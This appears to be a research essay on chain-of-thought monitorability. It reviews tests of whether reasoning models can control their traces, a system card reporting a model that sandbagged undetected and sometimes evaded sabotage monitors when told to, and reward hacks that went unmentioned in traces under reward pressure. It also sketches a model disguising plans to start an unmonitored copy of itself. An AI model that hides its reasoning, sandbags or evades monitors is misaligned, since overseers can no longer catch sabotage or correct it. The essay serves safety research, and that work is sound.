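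Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models, by contrast, could increase trace control. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They show what a model could keep out of its trace, but a model with that ability might still explain itself out of habit, the propensity that Korbak and colleagues describe. A model could also score poorly on both measures and still omit a motive it can act on without reasoning.

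### How well models control their traces

Eight months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain relevant keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

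Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and they often noted in their traces that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling them someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised the scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Larger open-weight models controlled their traces somewhat better than smaller ones, but the gains shrank as size increased. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in the one training run the team followed, where the control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by more than a factor of ten.

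Models may break an instruction more often in longer traces partly because each extra sentence is another chance to lapse. If a model follows the instruction in each sentence with probability q, and its lapses are independent, it follows the instruction throughout a trace of n sentences with probability qⁿ.

| Compliance per sentence | 10 sentences | 50 sentences | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
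| 92.2% | 44% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 96.4% | 69% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 99.0% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

A model can therefore score near zero on long traces while following the instruction in most sentences. Small improvements in reliability can also raise the score sharply.

OpenAI acknowledged that following a rule about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for evading a monitor, and that the tests might overestimate or underestimate control because they cover few kinds of it. The company did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, so it proposed the tests as an early warning and began reporting the scores with each new leading model.

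### The warning from GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in only 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. If a trace of that size has about 50 sentences, these scores correspond roughly to the three rows of the table. Per-sentence compliance would have risen only from about 92% to 99%, but the chance of completing a whole trace without a lapse rose about 36-fold.

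Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. Monitors that saw the traces, actions and outputs together also did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, according to passages from the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra tends to write shorter traces, but a comparison at equal lengths shows that this does not fully explain the problem.

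OpenAI then instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. It was less successful when the hidden task required substantial reasoning. Astra could solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its assigned one, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in the traces and concludes that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that require little reasoning.

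The mathematics test only partly supports this conclusion, because the monitor was looking for an irrelevant mathematics problem, and mathematical working is easy to recognise. A model planning to start an unmonitored copy of itself might need its trace to compare server loads and job schedules, but a monitor could mistake that reasoning for routine maintenance.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. Detection would have to fall by about half to explain the whole difference, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned. But a smaller fall could explain some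 of the difference.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached the same general conclusion in December, that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

The March and November results are compatible if reinforcement learning does not always affect trace control in the same way. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies, wrote around the time of Astra's release that control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The effect may therefore depend more on the kind of training than on the amount.

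Trace length could account for much of the fall in the OLMo model's score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes traces longer, and at 96.4% compliance per sentence, about 63 extra sentences would cut the score tenfold. The Astra comparison holds length roughly constant, so it would not show this effect.

The training tasks also differed. The OLMo run rewarded correct answers in mathematics, which does little to keep a model good at following instructions about style. Pachocki has pointed out that newer models work in more complex settings, where their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and a model that learns to word them carefully may apply the same skill to its trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a similar spread of habits.

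Traces can also become less informative if a new model learns by imitating older models' traces, because it may leave out whatever the older models learned to leave out. This makes Astra an imperfect example of a model without trace rewards, because graders accidentally saw some traces during the training of earlier OpenAI models.

These explanations fit the published results but are still guesses. To test them, researchers could train copies of one base model on mathematics alone, on tasks full of instructions and messages, and on each of these after imitating older models' traces, then compare how well the copies control their traces at equal trace lengths. General capability is unlikely to explain everything, since Cheng (2026) reports in a forum thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than any current model.

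### Keeping rewards off the trace still helps

The same thread quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run where the reward put pressure on the traces. Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the traces. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

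If those features track the true number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Not rewarding the trace therefore prevented one kind of damage in this experiment, but it cannot stop the changes that come from better pretraining.

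### What this implies for trace rewards

As models rely less on their traces, the same trace reward should become more likely to produce performative traces, because a model can rewrite its trace to get a higher score from a grader with less harm to its output. This is an inference from the results above, and the studies did not test it.

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when its trace contains useful working. A grader prefers polished traces that contribute nothing, and gives them a bonus of 0.1. Let a be the success rate with useful working, a₀ the rate without it, and b the bonus. Training favours the performative traces when

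b > a − a₀

| Success without useful working | Average reward, useful trace | Average reward, performative trace | Accuracy lost by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50 points |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20 points |
| 85% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 points |

The bonus is the same in every row, but only the last model gains by switching. Other improvements from training could easily mask its 5-point loss.

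Trace control could speed up the change, because a model with good control may produce the grader's preferred style more often from the start. In the simple model of training used for the coding agent, performative traces that receive 0.05 more reward than useful ones overtake them at about time 92 if they start at 1% of the total, and at about time 44 if they start at 10%.

The argument depends on the grader preferring the wrong traces. If a grader could reliably recognise an honest account of the model's plans, a model that didn't need its trace for working could give that account with little loss of accuracy. Rewards for restoring monitorability, such as the one in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, are meant to exploit this. The argument also doesn't apply to problems that a model still can't solve without writing out its working.

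That limit suggests a test that would take fairly few resources. Researchers could measure how often one model solves each of many tasks without a trace, then train it with an output reward, with and without a fixed trace reward. If the inference is right, the trace reward should reduce the output's dependence on the trace most, and accuracy least, on tasks the model could already solve without a trace. The run without a trace reward is essential because dependence may fall on those tasks anyway. Repeating the test on base models with different perplexities would show whether the effect grows as pretraining improves. The researchers would need to measure dependence by swapping or altering the content of traces, since a grader's score could rise equally for useful and performative traces.
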